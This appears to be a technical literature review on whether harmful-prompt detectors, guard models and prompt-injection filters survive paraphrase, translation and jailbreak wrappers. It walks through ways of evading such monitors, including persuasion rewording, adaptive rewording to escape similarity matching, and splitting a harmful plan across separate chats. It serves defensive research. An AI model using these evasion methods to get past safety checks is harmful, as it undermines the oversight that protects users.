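In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) tested trained classifiers on reworded prompts. They mainly studied activation probes, small classifiers that use the vectors a chatbot computes internally while processing a prompt. For comparison, they trained embedding classifiers on the same examples.

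The team took embeddings from all-mpnet-base-v2, one of the encoders that Li and colleagues tested, and left the encoder unchanged. One head was logistic regression, and the other was a small neural network with one hidden layer, which can pick up combinations of the embedding's numbers that a single weighted sum misses. The team also trained a TF-IDF classifier on single words and pairs of adjacent words.

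All three classifiers used the same 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts. The harmless prompts were unusually difficult because only 427 were ordinary instructions, from the Alpaca collection, and the other 1,573 came from sets of acceptable requests that chatbots tend to refuse by mistake. The researchers kept each prompt, its rewrites and its near-duplicates on the same side of the split between training and test data, so no classifier was tested on a rewrite of a prompt it had trained on.

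The rewording set has 2,248 prompts, 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless. Each keeps the label of its original request, but its wording suggests the opposite label.

| Part | Label | Prompts | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface rewording | harmful | 662 | question form, slang, technical terms, dialect or misspellings |
| Persuasion | harmful | 750 | an added argument makes the request seem legitimate |
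| Jailbreak wrapper | harmful | 300 | a disguise built from known tactics for getting past a chatbot's safety rules |
| Jailbreak wrapper | harmless | 300 | the same kind of disguise around a harmless request |
| Alarming wording | harmless | 236 | one or two words or phrases become violent- or criminal-sounding |

The surface and persuasion prompts come from *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), for which GPT-4 rewrote 440 requests phrased as commands in various writing styles and with five persuasion techniques. For the alarming prompts, Mishra and colleagues had one Claude model rewrite Alpaca instructions in alarming language and another check that each rewrite asked for the same thing and was still harmless. One rewrite reads "Create a 3-step plan to assassinate procrastination." The team read ten of the 236 pairs and found about two of them weak.

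The team did not choose any rewording for its effect on a detector, so this is a fixed test.

### How far the rankings fell

On 600 new prompts from the same sources as the training data, the embedding classifiers had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, about the same as Reflex-Guard's best head in its main test. The TF-IDF classifier, which counts words, reached 0.96 to 0.98, so prompts from familiar sources barely distinguish the two kinds of detector.

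On the rewording set, the AUROC fell to 0.794 for logistic regression and 0.811 for the neural network. Logistic regression ranked a random harmless prompt above a random harmful one about one time in five, compared with one or two times in a hundred on familiar prompts. The TF-IDF classifier fell to 0.75. Llama Guard 3, a far larger guard model, scored 0.811, the same as the neural network trained on 4,000 prompts.

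The embeddings' advantage over word counts was only 0.04 to 0.06. This may be because most of the rewordings still name the topic of the request, so a word-based classifier can still use some of the same words. Adding more training prompts of the same kind didn't help the linear head, which had already reached 0.80 with 500 prompts per class, a quarter of the final amount.

Mishra and colleagues used Jev, a hosted model from the company TypeSafe, as an upper reference. Jev estimates the probability that a prompt meets a written definition of harm, and it scored 0.90 on the same prompts. Wrong or doubtful labels therefore cannot explain why the embedding classifiers scored only about 0.8.

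### Catching harm at an equal number of false alarms

AUROC covers every threshold, including those that would flag far too many harmless prompts. Mishra and colleagues therefore also compared detectors at the same false-alarm rate, which they based on the behaviour of 15 chatbots. They counted a chatbot's refusal of a harmless prompt as a false alarm and its refusal of a harmful one as a catch. The median chatbot refused 4.5% of the harmless prompts in the rewording set and 32.1% of the harmful ones.

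For each chatbot, the team set a threshold at which the detector flagged as many harmless prompts as the chatbot had refused (about 24 of the 536 at the median rate). They then counted the harmful prompts it caught. The table gives medians over the 15 chatbots.

| Detector | AUROC on the rewording set | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF classifier | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Embedding, logistic regression | 0.794 | 32.7% |
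| Embedding, neural network | 0.811 | 34.9% |
| Activation probe, logistic regression | 0.809 | 31.5% |
| Activation probe, neural network | 0.809 | 36.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.811 | 39.5% |
| Jev | 0.90 | 66.8% |
| The chatbots' own refusals | – | 32.1% |

The embedding classifiers missed roughly two-thirds of the harmful prompts while flagging about one harmless prompt in twenty. They did about as well as the chatbots' own refusals. The neural network, for example, was clearly better than one chatbot, clearly worse than another and statistically indistinguishable from the other 13.

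The table also shows that detectors with similar AUROC can catch different numbers of harmful prompts. The TF-IDF classifier's AUROC is only 0.04 below that of logistic regression on embeddings, but it caught 27% fewer harmful prompts. Llama Guard 3 has the same AUROC as the neural network on embeddings but caught more, because the number caught at a low false-alarm rate depends on which prompts get the very highest scores.

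Matching matters because a detector can seem to withstand rewording merely by flagging more of everything. Mishra and colleagues showed this by setting thresholds for a false-alarm rate of about 1% on plain, familiar prompts, then applying them to the rewording set. An activation probe flagged 72% of the persuasion prompts and 79% of the harmful jailbreak prompts that the chatbots had answered. It also flagged 35% of the harmless reworded prompts, or about 188, which a test with only harmful prompts would not have shown. Llama Guard 3 flagged 37% of the harmless reworded prompts.

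In the matched comparison, the scores of only about 24 harmless prompts determine each threshold, so a few unusual prompts can shift the result. The choice of harmless prompts can matter too, although it made little difference to the neural network on embeddings. The network's median lead over the refusals was 1.2 percentage points with all the harmless prompts, 0.8 with the jailbreak ones alone and 3.4 with the alarming ones alone.

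### How much of the fall is due to paraphrase

Only part of the rewording set consists of paraphrases. Among the harmful prompts, the surface rewordings come closest, since a question or a sentence in slang can make the same request as the original command. Misspellings fit the definition of a paraphrase less well because they change the tokens but not the choice of words. Among the harmless prompts, the alarming ones also keep the original request. The surface rewordings and the alarming prompts together make up 898 of the 2,248 prompts, or 40%.

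The other 60% add content. A persuasion prompt adds an argument for the request, and a jailbreak wrapper can surround the request with a whole scenario. With mean pooling, long additions dilute the request's effect on the embedding. A detector that misses such a prompt has still failed, because the harmful request is still there, but finding a request inside a longer text is a different problem from recognising a reworded one.

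The overall AUROC cannot show which kind of change made harmful requests harder to detect. It is a weighted average of the AUROCs on the three harmful parts, with weights of 39% for surface rewording, 44% for persuasion and 17.5% for jailbreak wrappers. Logistic regression on embeddings had an overall AUROC of 0.794. A classifier could get the same total by scoring 0.794 on every part, or with hypothetical scores of 0.92 on the surface rewordings, 0.70 on the persuasion prompts and 0.75 on the jailbreak prompts.

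Some of the fall may come from the requests themselves rather than their rewording. The classifiers' training data included neither SORRY-Bench nor the collection that supplied the jailbreak prompts, so the underlying requests were new as well as the wording. The 44 topics in SORRY-Bench range from terrorism to medical, legal or financial advice. A detector trained on more obvious harms might give a low score to a request for investment advice however it is worded.

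To separate the two effects, Mishra and colleagues measured a "rewording drop" for each part. They calculated an AUROC for the original requests against familiar prompts of the opposite label, did the same for the reworded versions, and subtracted the second AUROC from the first. They show the drops for the embedding classifiers only in a chart, but report that the loss from persuasion remained even with 2,000 training examples per class.

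Llama Guard 3's AUROC was 1.000 on familiar prompts and 0.811 on the rewording set, yet no part had a drop of more than 0.03. The unfamiliar requests could account for much of that gap, but small drops can also combine into a large one. Suppose plain harmful prompts score 5 and plain harmless ones score 0, and rewording lowers the harmful ones to 3 and raises the harmless ones to 4. Both drops are zero, because reworded harmful prompts still score above plain harmless ones, and plain harmful prompts still score above reworded harmless ones. But when both kinds are reworded, every harmless prompt scores above every harmful one. The measure also doesn't capture changes of verdict at a fixed threshold, and persuasion changed many of Llama Guard 3's verdicts while barely affecting its ranking of prompts.

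Other systems in the same study suggest that persuasion reduces performance far more than surface rewording does. Latent Guard is a detector that compares a chatbot's activations with the averages for harmful and harmless prompts. When it was trained on 2,000 examples per class, surface rewording lowered its AUROC by only 0.02, while persuasion lowered it by 0.10 to 0.37, depending on the chatbot. The chatbots refused a median of 94% of familiar harmful prompts, 65% of the surface rewordings, 24% of the harmful jailbreak prompts and 5% of the persuasion prompts. If embedding classifiers follow the same pattern, strict paraphrase explains the smaller part of their drop in performance.

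Changes in style alone can still defeat some detectors. *Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization* (2026) introduces HyPE, a detector that works in a curved embedding space, and tests it on prompts that a style-transfer model rewrote while trying to preserve their meaning. With 40% of each prompt rewritten, HyPE's evasion rate was lower than the next-best detector's by 0.21 and 0.55 on two of the three datasets. On the third, three of the five detectors failed to catch the harmful prompts. The rewriting was adaptive, so these rates are not comparable with those from a fixed set of prompts.

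### Embeddings compared with a chatbot's internal activations

A chatbot computes a vector for every token at each of its layers. Those vectors have to support a full reply, so they might contain more about a request than a general-purpose embedding does, but earlier tests had given reasons to doubt this. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless collection of prompts. The probes were at least 98% accurate on new prompts from the same collections, but detected only 0% to 43% of the prompts in two unfamiliar harmful collections. A simple classifier based on word counts was also above 95% accurate on most of the familiar data.

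The same team then tested paraphrase on harmless text. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts with something innocent while keeping the grammar, so a question about making a weapon might become "How to make a bread". In tests with three chatbots and two collections, the probes correctly labelled only 21% to 37% of these texts as harmless. GPT-4o next rephrased the same texts with different sentence patterns, and the share rose to between 83% and 100%. The meaning was harmless throughout, so the rewording alone changed most of the verdicts. Rewording has this effect when the shift in style lines up with a head's weights. Training on a single source per class makes such alignment likely, because each source has a recognisable style.

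Mishra and colleagues trained their probes on a much broader mix, the same 4,000 prompts used for the embedding classifiers. They took the activations at the last token of the user's request, the first point at which the chatbot has processed all of it. The probes and the embedding classifiers used the same two kinds of head, so they differed mainly in the representation. The results were nearly equal. With logistic regression, AUROC was higher for the activations by a median of 0.015, and the difference was clearly positive for three chatbots and clearly negative for one. With the neural network, the difference was −0.001. With only 500 examples per class, the activations did worse, with a best AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.80 for logistic regression on embeddings.

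The activations had one clear advantage, which was on persuasion prompts. The linear probe's AUROC on these was 0.11 higher than the embedding classifier's, and higher for all 15 chatbots. With 2,000 training examples per class, persuasion did not reduce the probe's performance, as it did for the embedding classifiers. The chatbots' activations therefore contained the information needed to recognise a request behind an argument, and a linear head could use it. Persuasion prompts are 44% of the harmful ones, so a gain of 0.11 on them should raise the overall AUROC by about 0.05 if the harmless prompts in the comparison were the same. The actual rise was only 0.015, which suggests that the probe ranked the surface and jailbreak prompts somewhat worse than the embedding classifier did.

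Latent Guard caught more harmful prompts when it used activations from just before the reply, reaching 43.9% at the matched false-alarm rate. However, these scores closely followed whether each chatbot would refuse, so Latent Guard tended to miss requests that the chatbot would readily answer. An embedding classifier does not depend on the chatbot in this way, so it can serve as an independent check, though it catches fewer harmful prompts at this false-alarm rate.

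The probes also seemed much better at ignoring alarming words. When Mishra and colleagues set the threshold using only harmless prompts that sounded alarming, the linear probe caught 47 percentage points more harmful prompts than the chatbots' refusals did, and the neural network on embeddings caught 3 points more. Most of the harmless training prompts sounded alarming, so the probe had probably learned to discount such words. The embedding classifier had trained on the same prompts but had not learned to do this.

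But at that threshold the probe flagged 59% of the harmless jailbreak-style prompts, compared with 4% for the refusals. For example, a probe on the chatbot Qwen3-8B wrongly flagged a question about Stephen Hawking's contributions to science placed inside a fictitious message about a system upgrade. When the threshold was set on the harmless jailbreak-style prompts instead, the linear probe caught 8 percentage points fewer harmful prompts than the refusals did. The probe's false alarms had shifted from prompts with alarming words to prompts with jailbreak wrappers, and a test with only one kind of harmless prompt would have missed this.

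## Detectors that compare a prompt with stored examples

Detectors that search a library of known attacks usually flag a prompt if its highest cosine similarity to any stored attack reaches a threshold. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* lists detecting paraphrased attacks with few misses as one advantage of this design. Whether a detector achieves this depends on how far a paraphrase's embedding is from that of the original attack and on which other stored attacks are nearby.

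### How far a stored example reaches

A cosine threshold of 0.80 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees, so the detector flags any prompt within 37 degrees of a stored attack. A paraphrase with a cosine of 0.75 to its seed prompt is about 41 degrees away, so the detector misses it unless another stored attack is within 37 degrees of the paraphrase.

Schubert (2021), in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*, derives how close that other attack can be. Angles behave like ordinary distances, because a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct path. The common "cosine distance", 1 minus the cosine, lacks this property. For vectors at 0, 30 and 60 degrees, the two short steps have cosine distances of 0.13 each, but the direct distance is 0.50. Schubert therefore works with angles and converts the result back to cosines. If the paraphrase has similarity s to the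 seed, and another stored attack has similarity t to the seed, their similarity to each other lies in the range

s × t ± √((1 − s²)(1 − t²))

With s = 0.75 and t = 0.90, this is 0.675 ± 0.288, so the similarity between the paraphrase and the other attack can be anything from 0.39 to 0.96. If the two texts differ from the seed in unrelated ways, their similarity is close to 0.675, because unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The detector would then miss the paraphrase even though the other attack is very similar to the seed. The other attack helps only if it differs from the seed in a similar direction to the paraphrase, for example because both texts turn a command into a polite question.

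An operator could catch the paraphrase by lowering the threshold to 0.75, but every stored attack would then match prompts up to 41 degrees away instead of 37, even where the attack lies close to harmless prompts. Storing the paraphrase itself adds coverage only around that one example. Adding an entry can never lower a prompt's highest similarity, so at a fixed threshold a larger store flags everything the smaller one flagged and usually more, including more harmless prompts.

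Semantic caches apply the same rule to ordinary questions. They save a chatbot's answers and reuse one when a new question is similar enough to an old one. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026) reports that a cache with a threshold of 0.80 found a match for 85.6% of short search queries, with an error rate of 34.3%. Raising the threshold to 0.97 cut the error rate to 4.7% but also cut matches to 28.1% of queries. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) explains that adding a condition to a question can change the correct answer while barely changing the question's embedding. Kim and colleagues' questions about real and video-game crimes pose the same problem for a harm detector.

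*LaCache* (2026) describes a way to allow for harmless rewording when setting a cache's similarity threshold. The developers measure the similarity of 500 pairs of harmless paraphrases and set the threshold at the value that 95% of the pairs exceed, capped at 0.80. A detector's developers could do the same with paraphrases of stored attacks. This would limit misses on that kind of paraphrase, but they would still have to measure how many harmless prompts the threshold flags.

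### A fixed English store and translated prompts

In *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026) tested the nearest-example rule with a codebook (stored set) of 13,811 English attack prompts. To build the codebook, they took 15,237 unsafe examples from a public collection, removed duplicates and malformed texts, and kept the prompts that at least one of two guard models classified as unsafe. They encoded texts with BGE-M3, a multilingual model that outputs 1,024 numbers per text.

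The team tested the codebook on English prompts and on Russian, Chinese and Arabic machine translations from two programs. A translation shares almost no words with the original, so this is an extreme test of how the detector handles new vocabulary. The test also favours the detector, because developers of multilingual encoders aim to place translations close together. The table shows the share of harmful prompts the detector caught when the team set the threshold for a false-alarm rate of about 1%.

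| Test prompts | English | Translated |
|---|---|---|
| Same collection as the codebook | 25.6% | 20.1–22.8% |
| A second prompt-injection collection | 91.9% | 78.5–87.7% |
| JailbreakBench, a varied set of harmful requests | 23.0% | 14.0–21.0% |
| Aegis 2.0, a broad content-safety collection | 3.3% | 4.5–6.4% |

Translation reduced detection on three of the four sets, but detection varied far more between sets. On Aegis, the detector missed nearly all the harmful prompts even in English. Alanova and colleagues conclude that the codebook captures standard attack templates and does not generalise reliably to varied or "adversarially rephrased" content. Their experiment is better evidence about varied content than about rephrasing, because the harder sets contain different requests as well as different wording.

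The detector scored low on the codebook's own collection, even though those attacks should resemble the stored ones, because the collection's harmless prompts also resemble the stored attacks. Keeping false alarms on English prompts to about 1% required a threshold of about 0.79 there, compared with 0.68 on the second prompt-injection collection. Lowering the threshold from 0.790 to 0.725, a change of about six degrees in angle, raised detection from 27.2% to 78.0% and false alarms from 1.3% to 28.4%.

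For translated prompts from the same collection, thresholds of only 0.73 to 0.75 gave a similar false-alarm rate. Translation had made both harmless and harmful prompts less similar to the English codebook. An operator who kept the English threshold would have fewer false alarms in other languages but would miss more attacks.

The choice of encoder also matters. When one of the programs translated the harmful prompts in the codebook's own collection into Chinese, the detector caught 21.6% of them with BGE-M3 but only 4.8% with multilingual-e5-large, another multilingual encoder. The two encoders had performed almost equally well in English.

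The paper contains two conflicting sets of AUROC values for the translated prompts in the second collection, 0.85 to 0.88 and 0.98 to 0.99. The higher set must be closer to the truth. At one threshold, the detector caught 93.1% of the harmful prompts in one Russian version and correctly passed 95.4% of the harmless ones. It therefore scored every harmful prompt it caught above every harmless prompt it passed, so the AUROC for that version is at least 0.931 × 0.954, or about 0.89.

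Alanova and colleagues also varied the size of the codebook. The next table compares results on English prompts for the whole codebook and a random quarter of it.

| Test prompts | Quarter: harmful flagged | Quarter: harmless flagged | Whole: harmful flagged | Whole: harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection as the codebook | 94.8% | 63.2% | 98.1% | 80.1% |
| Second prompt-injection collection | 82.4% | 0.7% | 94.0% | 1.8% |
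| JailbreakBench | 62.0% | 28.0% | 80.0% | 55.0% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 16.9% | 5.5% | 28.8% | 11.8% |

Quadrupling the number of stored examples was worthwhile on the second collection, where the detector caught 12 more of every 100 harmful prompts and flagged about one more of every 100 harmless ones. On JailbreakBench, it caught 18 more and flagged 27 more. The added examples were new attacks from the same source, not paraphrases, so the table does not show how many more false alarms adding paraphrases would cause. The rates are consistent with a threshold of 0.66, which the team proposes for all languages and intended to keep false alarms near 1%. On two of the four sets, the detector flagged more than half of the harmless English prompts at that threshold.

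This affects the paper's most favourable result, an average reduction of 96.2% in successful attacks from the codebook's own collection when the filter was placed in front of three chatbots. Judging by the reported counts, only eight of 500 Russian prompts got past the filter in one of these tests. At a false-alarm rate of about 1%, roughly three-quarters would have got past. The filter must therefore have used a threshold that blocks far more prompts, including many harmless ones. On Aegis, the average reduction was 18.6%.

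### Training the encoder on shared intent

Another approach changes which texts the encoder places close together. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies users who split a harmful plan into innocent-looking questions and ask them in separate chats. Questions about home printing and resale websites, for example, could both belong to a plan to sell fake concert tickets. The detector has to find related questions in a store of past ones, which is harder than matching a paraphrase to its seed because the questions may share neither words nor topic.

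The team trained MiniLM, a model with 22 million parameters, to place questions from the same plan close together and questions from different plans further apart. Half of the plans in the main training set were harmless. For the test, they used 2,005 questions from 334 new plans and had a language model reword each question once. For each question, they measured Recall@10, the share of the other questions from its plan that appear among its ten nearest neighbours.

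| Encoder | Original wording | Reworded | Loss from rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM before this training | 0.691 | 0.530 | 0.161 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.719 | 0.588 | 0.131 |
| MiniLM trained on shared intent | 0.766 | 0.649 | 0.117 |

On reworded questions, the trained encoder scored 0.649, compared with 0.588 for Qwen3-Embedding, a general encoder more than 25 times its size. The comparison with untrained MiniLM isolates the effect of training better, because the network is the same. Training raised the score by 0.119 on reworded questions and by 0.075 on questions in their original wording. It therefore improved matching in general and made the encoder somewhat less sensitive to rewording, though rewording still lowered its score by about 15%.

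Part of the gain comes from training on similar rewordings. The training data included three paraphrases of each question in the main set, written by a model from the same Qwen3 family as the one that reworded the test questions. Without these paraphrases and some additional harmful plans, the trained encoder scored 0.615, still above Qwen3-Embedding. Liao and colleagues added the paraphrases and the extra plans together, so their separate effects are unknown. The encoder might also do less well on questions reworded by a person or a different model.

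Similar questions with different purposes caused most of the remaining errors. When the team mixed the test questions in their original wording with 50,000 real chatbot queries, the nearest neighbour came from the right plan 95.7% of the time. Adding five close neighbours from other plans for each question reduced this to 77.2%. The team chose those neighbours with the trained encoder, which made the test especially hard for that encoder, but it still did better than the four others. When the team also added all the questions from 24 competing plans, the encoders found a correct nearest neighbour for only 51% to 62% of harmful questions, compared with 88% to 96% of harmless ones.

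Liao and colleagues use similarity only to find a question's nearest neighbours. A language model then takes the question and these neighbours, infers the likely plan, and classifies it as harmful or harmless. With five neighbours from the trained encoder, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 76.5% of the reworded harmful questions and 9.0% of the harmless ones. With neighbours from untrained MiniLM, it flagged 68.9% of the harmful questions. Because the language model makes the final decision, the search can return loosely related texts without each one causing a false alarm. However, the operator must run a language model and keep users' past questions.

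### Rewording that escapes the match but weakens the attack

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) also backs up its similarity search with a language model. The system first compares a prompt with about 2,400 stored attacks and computes a score from the three most similar. If the score is too low to flag the prompt, a language model compares the prompt with summaries of attack strategies from 30 research papers. A further check examines the chatbot's reply.

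The team ran an adaptive test of the stored-prompt match. They had a language model reword each of 1,440 attack prompts until its similarity score fell below the threshold or the attempts ran out. The table gives all results as shares of these prompts.

| Outcome | Original prompts | Reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Escaped the stored-prompt match | – | 16.1% |
| Also passed the strategy check | 6.9% | 3.3% |
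| Made the chatbot produce harmful content | 4.9% | 1.4% |

Although the test was designed to defeat matching, about 84% of the reworded prompts still matched a stored example. Many attacks in the test use fixed templates, and the store holds many examples of them, so a prompt that moves away from one stored example may still be close to another. The strategy check then caught 184 of the 232 prompts that didn't match. Rewording reduced the number of successful attacks from about 71 to 20.

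Chang and colleagues suggest that rewording a prompt to make it less like known attacks may also weaken the features that make it work. The figures give this some support. Among prompts that passed both input checks, about 71% of the originals succeeded against the chatbot, compared with 42% of the reworded ones. An attack that depends on specific wording can lose its effect when the words change, even if the request stays the same.

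This explanation does not account for the better detection before the prompt reached the chatbot, because weakening the signs of a known strategy should have made the prompts harder for the strategy check to recognise. The language model may instead have replaced a confusing disguise with plainer text, or softened some requests until they no longer asked for the same thing. A softened request would count as a failed attack without showing how the detector handles paraphrase. The test also aimed only for a low similarity score, so it does not show how many prompts would pass if rewordings were chosen to get past both checks.

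In another experiment, the same team started with an empty store and added each attack that the input checks missed but the reply check caught. After about 90 attack prompts, input detection had risen from 3% to 80% on average. A few examples were enough to detect attacks built on fixed templates. Detection remained much weaker for two methods that repeatedly rewrite a prompt, because the rewritten prompts vary more in meaning and a few stored examples cover fewer of them.

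GuardrailAgent flagged 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts, compared with 0.1% for the guard model Llama Guard 4. One flagged prompt was a request for a one-day itinerary in Rome. The closest entry in the store was a request to plan an adventure trip, which also looks harmless but came from a public collection of jailbreak prompts. A mislabelled entry like this causes false alarms for every prompt close to it, and a system that collects its examples automatically can easily add more.

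### Distance from a clean version as the warning sign

In the nearest-example rule, a prompt that moves away from the stored attacks looks safer. Sekar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection*, treat movement as the sign of an attack. Their detector compares a prompt with a clean counterpart, a version without any injected instructions, and computes

drift = 1 − cosine similarity

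The detector flags the prompt if the drift exceeds a threshold. The team used emails that contain instructions aimed at an AI assistant, and had GPT-3.5 write a clean version of each. They also generated pairs of clean texts, then trained four encoders to treat those pairs as similar and the pairs with an injected text as different.

With an ordinary encoder, the drift score could easily rank a harmless rewording above a real attack. A faithful paraphrase with a cosine of 0.75 to the original has a drift of 0.25. If someone adds a 10-token instruction to a 90-token email, and the two parts have perpendicular mean vectors of equal length, then with mean pooling the cosine between the old and new versions is 0.9/√(0.9² + 0.1²), or 0.994, so the drift is only 0.006. Any threshold low enough to catch this injection would also flag the paraphrase. Training can correct this ranking only if it makes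 the encoder insensitive to changes in wording but sensitive to small changes in purpose.

In a test on 51,603 pairs, the trained detectors flagged 86% to 98% of injected texts, depending on the encoder and the type of attack, and 1.7% to 5.5% of clean pairs. The overall detection rates are less certain, because the paper reports 81.8% for one encoder even though that encoder's rate for every type of attack is at least 86.2%.

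Sekar and colleagues describe generating about 86,000 clean pairs with a language model but give no measure of how much the wording differs within a pair. The false-alarm rate of 1.7% to 5.5% is good evidence that the encoders learned to ignore harmless rewording if the pairs are free paraphrases, but almost no evidence if they are near-copies. Reporting false alarms separately for pairs with high and low lexical overlap would show whether the encoders ignore rewording.

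The encoders may have learned to detect the disguise around an injected instruction instead of the instruction itself, because the disguise is enough to tell the two versions apart in some injected pairs. In one example, an email contains a claim that its reader has administrative authority and a request to send a message to a teacher. The clean version drops the claim but keeps the request. Other clean versions remove odd symbols and false system markers but keep the instruction they surrounded. An encoder trained on such pairs may miss the same instruction in ordinary prose.

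The method is also harder to use on new prompts than the test suggests. A new email does not come with a clean counterpart, so the operator would need a model to write one, and that rewriting would add some drift to harmless emails. The team also set the threshold to flag about half of all pairs, the true share of attacks in the test. In a mailbox where one email in a hundred contains an attack, that rate would be far too high.

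Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues use drift more cautiously. Their system measures how far a chatbot's reply drifts from a sample reply that fits its assigned role. It sends high-drift replies for further review instead of blocking them, because legitimate replies also vary. An operator could treat drift in prompts the same way, so that a harmless rewording would lead to an extra check instead of a refusal.

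## Guard models scored on sets of paraphrases

Guard models can use every word of a text, whereas the embedding-based detectors described so far use only a single vector. Rewording still changes guard models' verdicts, so the single vector may not be what causes the other detectors' errors. Llama Guard 3, for example, ranked Mishra and colleagues' reworded prompts no better than a small classifier on frozen embeddings did.

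*When Safety Blocks Sense* (2025) notes that evaluations of guard models mostly report overall refusal rates and rarely check whether a model accepts some phrasings of a request and rejects others. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) ran this kind of check on six guard models, extending their earlier workshop paper *When Meaning Doesn’t Matter*.

### How often a paraphrase flips the verdict

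Pinneri and Louizos reworded chatbot replies, not prompts. The guard models they tested can see the user's prompt, but their task is to label the reply. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about detectors that screen prompts.

The researchers took prompts from ToxiGen, a hate speech research dataset, and generated replies with a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B. They had the same model rephrase each reply while keeping its meaning and tone, then check that each new version still meant the same. Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 and Google's ShieldGemma, each in a smaller and a larger size, scored the versions that passed. Each score is the probability that a reply is safe, so higher is better, unlike the harm scores in earlier sections. The guard models label a reply "unsafe" if it scores below 0.5. In one example, the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" scored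 0.98, while "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" scored 0.41.

The label flip rate is the share of original replies for which at least one paraphrase gets the opposite label. Pinneri and Louizos calculated it separately for originals in three score ranges.

| Guard model | Confidently unsafe (0 to 0.25) | Ambiguous (between) | Confidently safe (0.75 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
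| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

Flips in the ambiguous band are unsurprising, because a small change in score can cross 0.5. Flips of confidently unsafe replies matter more, because a harmful reply could get past the guard model if it were reworded. In all six models, these were far more common than flips of confidently safe replies.

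Part of that imbalance would appear in any detector with noisy scores. Suppose most replies are safe and wording adds random noise to every score. When a reply gets a rare low score, the score is then often low partly by chance, so the reply's paraphrases, each with its own noise, tend to score closer to a typical safe reply.

The percentages for unsafe replies may also be based on very few cases. Pinneri and Louizos do not report how many replies each band contains, but the percentages limit the possible counts. Granite Guardian 8B's 0.06% requires more than 1,500 confidently safe replies, because one flip among fewer would round to a higher percentage. For Llama Guard 3 8B, the flip rate among all replies that scored below 0.5 was 59.09%, and the smallest counts that give this percentage are 13 out of 22. With 22 replies, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 39% to 77%. The 50%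 in the table would be based on even fewer replies, because it excludes those between 0.25 and 0.5.

Some of the paraphrases may not mean the same as the originals. Pinneri and Louizos tested Qwen's judgement on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5. When Qwen accepted a pair as having the same meaning, the human rating was at least 4 only 64% of the time. Accepting only its most confident answers raised this to 92%, but kept fewer than 7% of the true paraphrases. The pairs Qwen accepted in the main test may have been true paraphrases more often, because only about a quarter of the rated pairs were, and a model that tries to paraphrase should succeed more often than that. But a failed paraphrase is usually close to the original and hard to reject.

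In one published pair, Llama Guard 3 8B gave "Don't let anyone in" a score of 0.21 and its supposed paraphrase, "Prevent any unauthorized access", a score of 0.90. Only the first sentence excludes authorised people, so the two verdicts need not agree. People also did not label the replies in this test as safe or unsafe, so when the verdict flips between paraphrases, the test cannot show which verdict is wrong.

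Pinneri and Louizos also wrote two sets of 15 to 18 paraphrases by hand, one of refusals and one of agreements, and scored them as replies to many prompts. Llama Guard 3 8B gave "Hmm, let's talk about something else!" an average score of 0.976, but for at least one prompt the paraphrase's score differed from the original refusal's by 0.988, almost the whole scale. For a refusal that kept the original's phrase about "harmful discussions", the difference was never more than 0.035. The average score can therefore be high even when the model fails completely on a few combinations of prompt and wording.

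### Why larger sets produce more flips

Because the label flip rate counts a set as flipped if any paraphrase flips, it depends on how many paraphrases the set contains. If each one flips with probability q, independently of the others, the probability of at least one flip among n paraphrases is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each paraphrase independently has a 5% chance of flipping the verdict, the chance that at least one does is 5% for one paraphrase, 23% for five, 54% for 15 and 92% for 50. A flip rate of 50% over 15 paraphrases requires only a 4.5% chance per paraphrase. Flip rates from two studies are therefore comparable only if their sets are about the same size. The rate over a whole set is more relevant to a user who can keep trying new wordings, while the rate per paraphrase is more relevant to one who writes a request once.

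In practice, different changes tend to flip the same texts, because some texts are easier to flip than others. Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, tested 13 guard models and two versions of the general-purpose model Mistral on 100 unsafe prompts. Each of five kinds of typing error made Llama Guard 3 8B miss 6% to 13% of the prompts. It missed 20% under at least one kind, but would have missed 39% if the misses had been independent. Bassani and Sanchez also rewrote the prompts in indirect language, which raised the model's miss rate from 1% to 32%. They did this by hand because automatic methods often changed the meaning. The four Granite Guardian models missed only 3% to 9% of the indirect prompts. They also caught nearly all the misspelled unsafe prompts, but they flagged 7% to 62% of harmless prompts with the same kinds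 of error, while the other models flagged at most 3%, so part of their resistance to typing errors comes from flagging misspelled text in general. All the prompts were in English, and the unsafe ones were blatant, so subtler requests could be harder to catch.

Guard models sometimes change their verdicts for reasons unrelated to wording. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) measured these changes in 19 guards that decide whether an AI agent may carry out its next action. They reworded the user's request in six ways, including typing errors, a human paraphrase and several styles written by a language model, and left the 1,220 recorded actions unchanged. As a control, they made a version of the request that differed from the original only in spacing.

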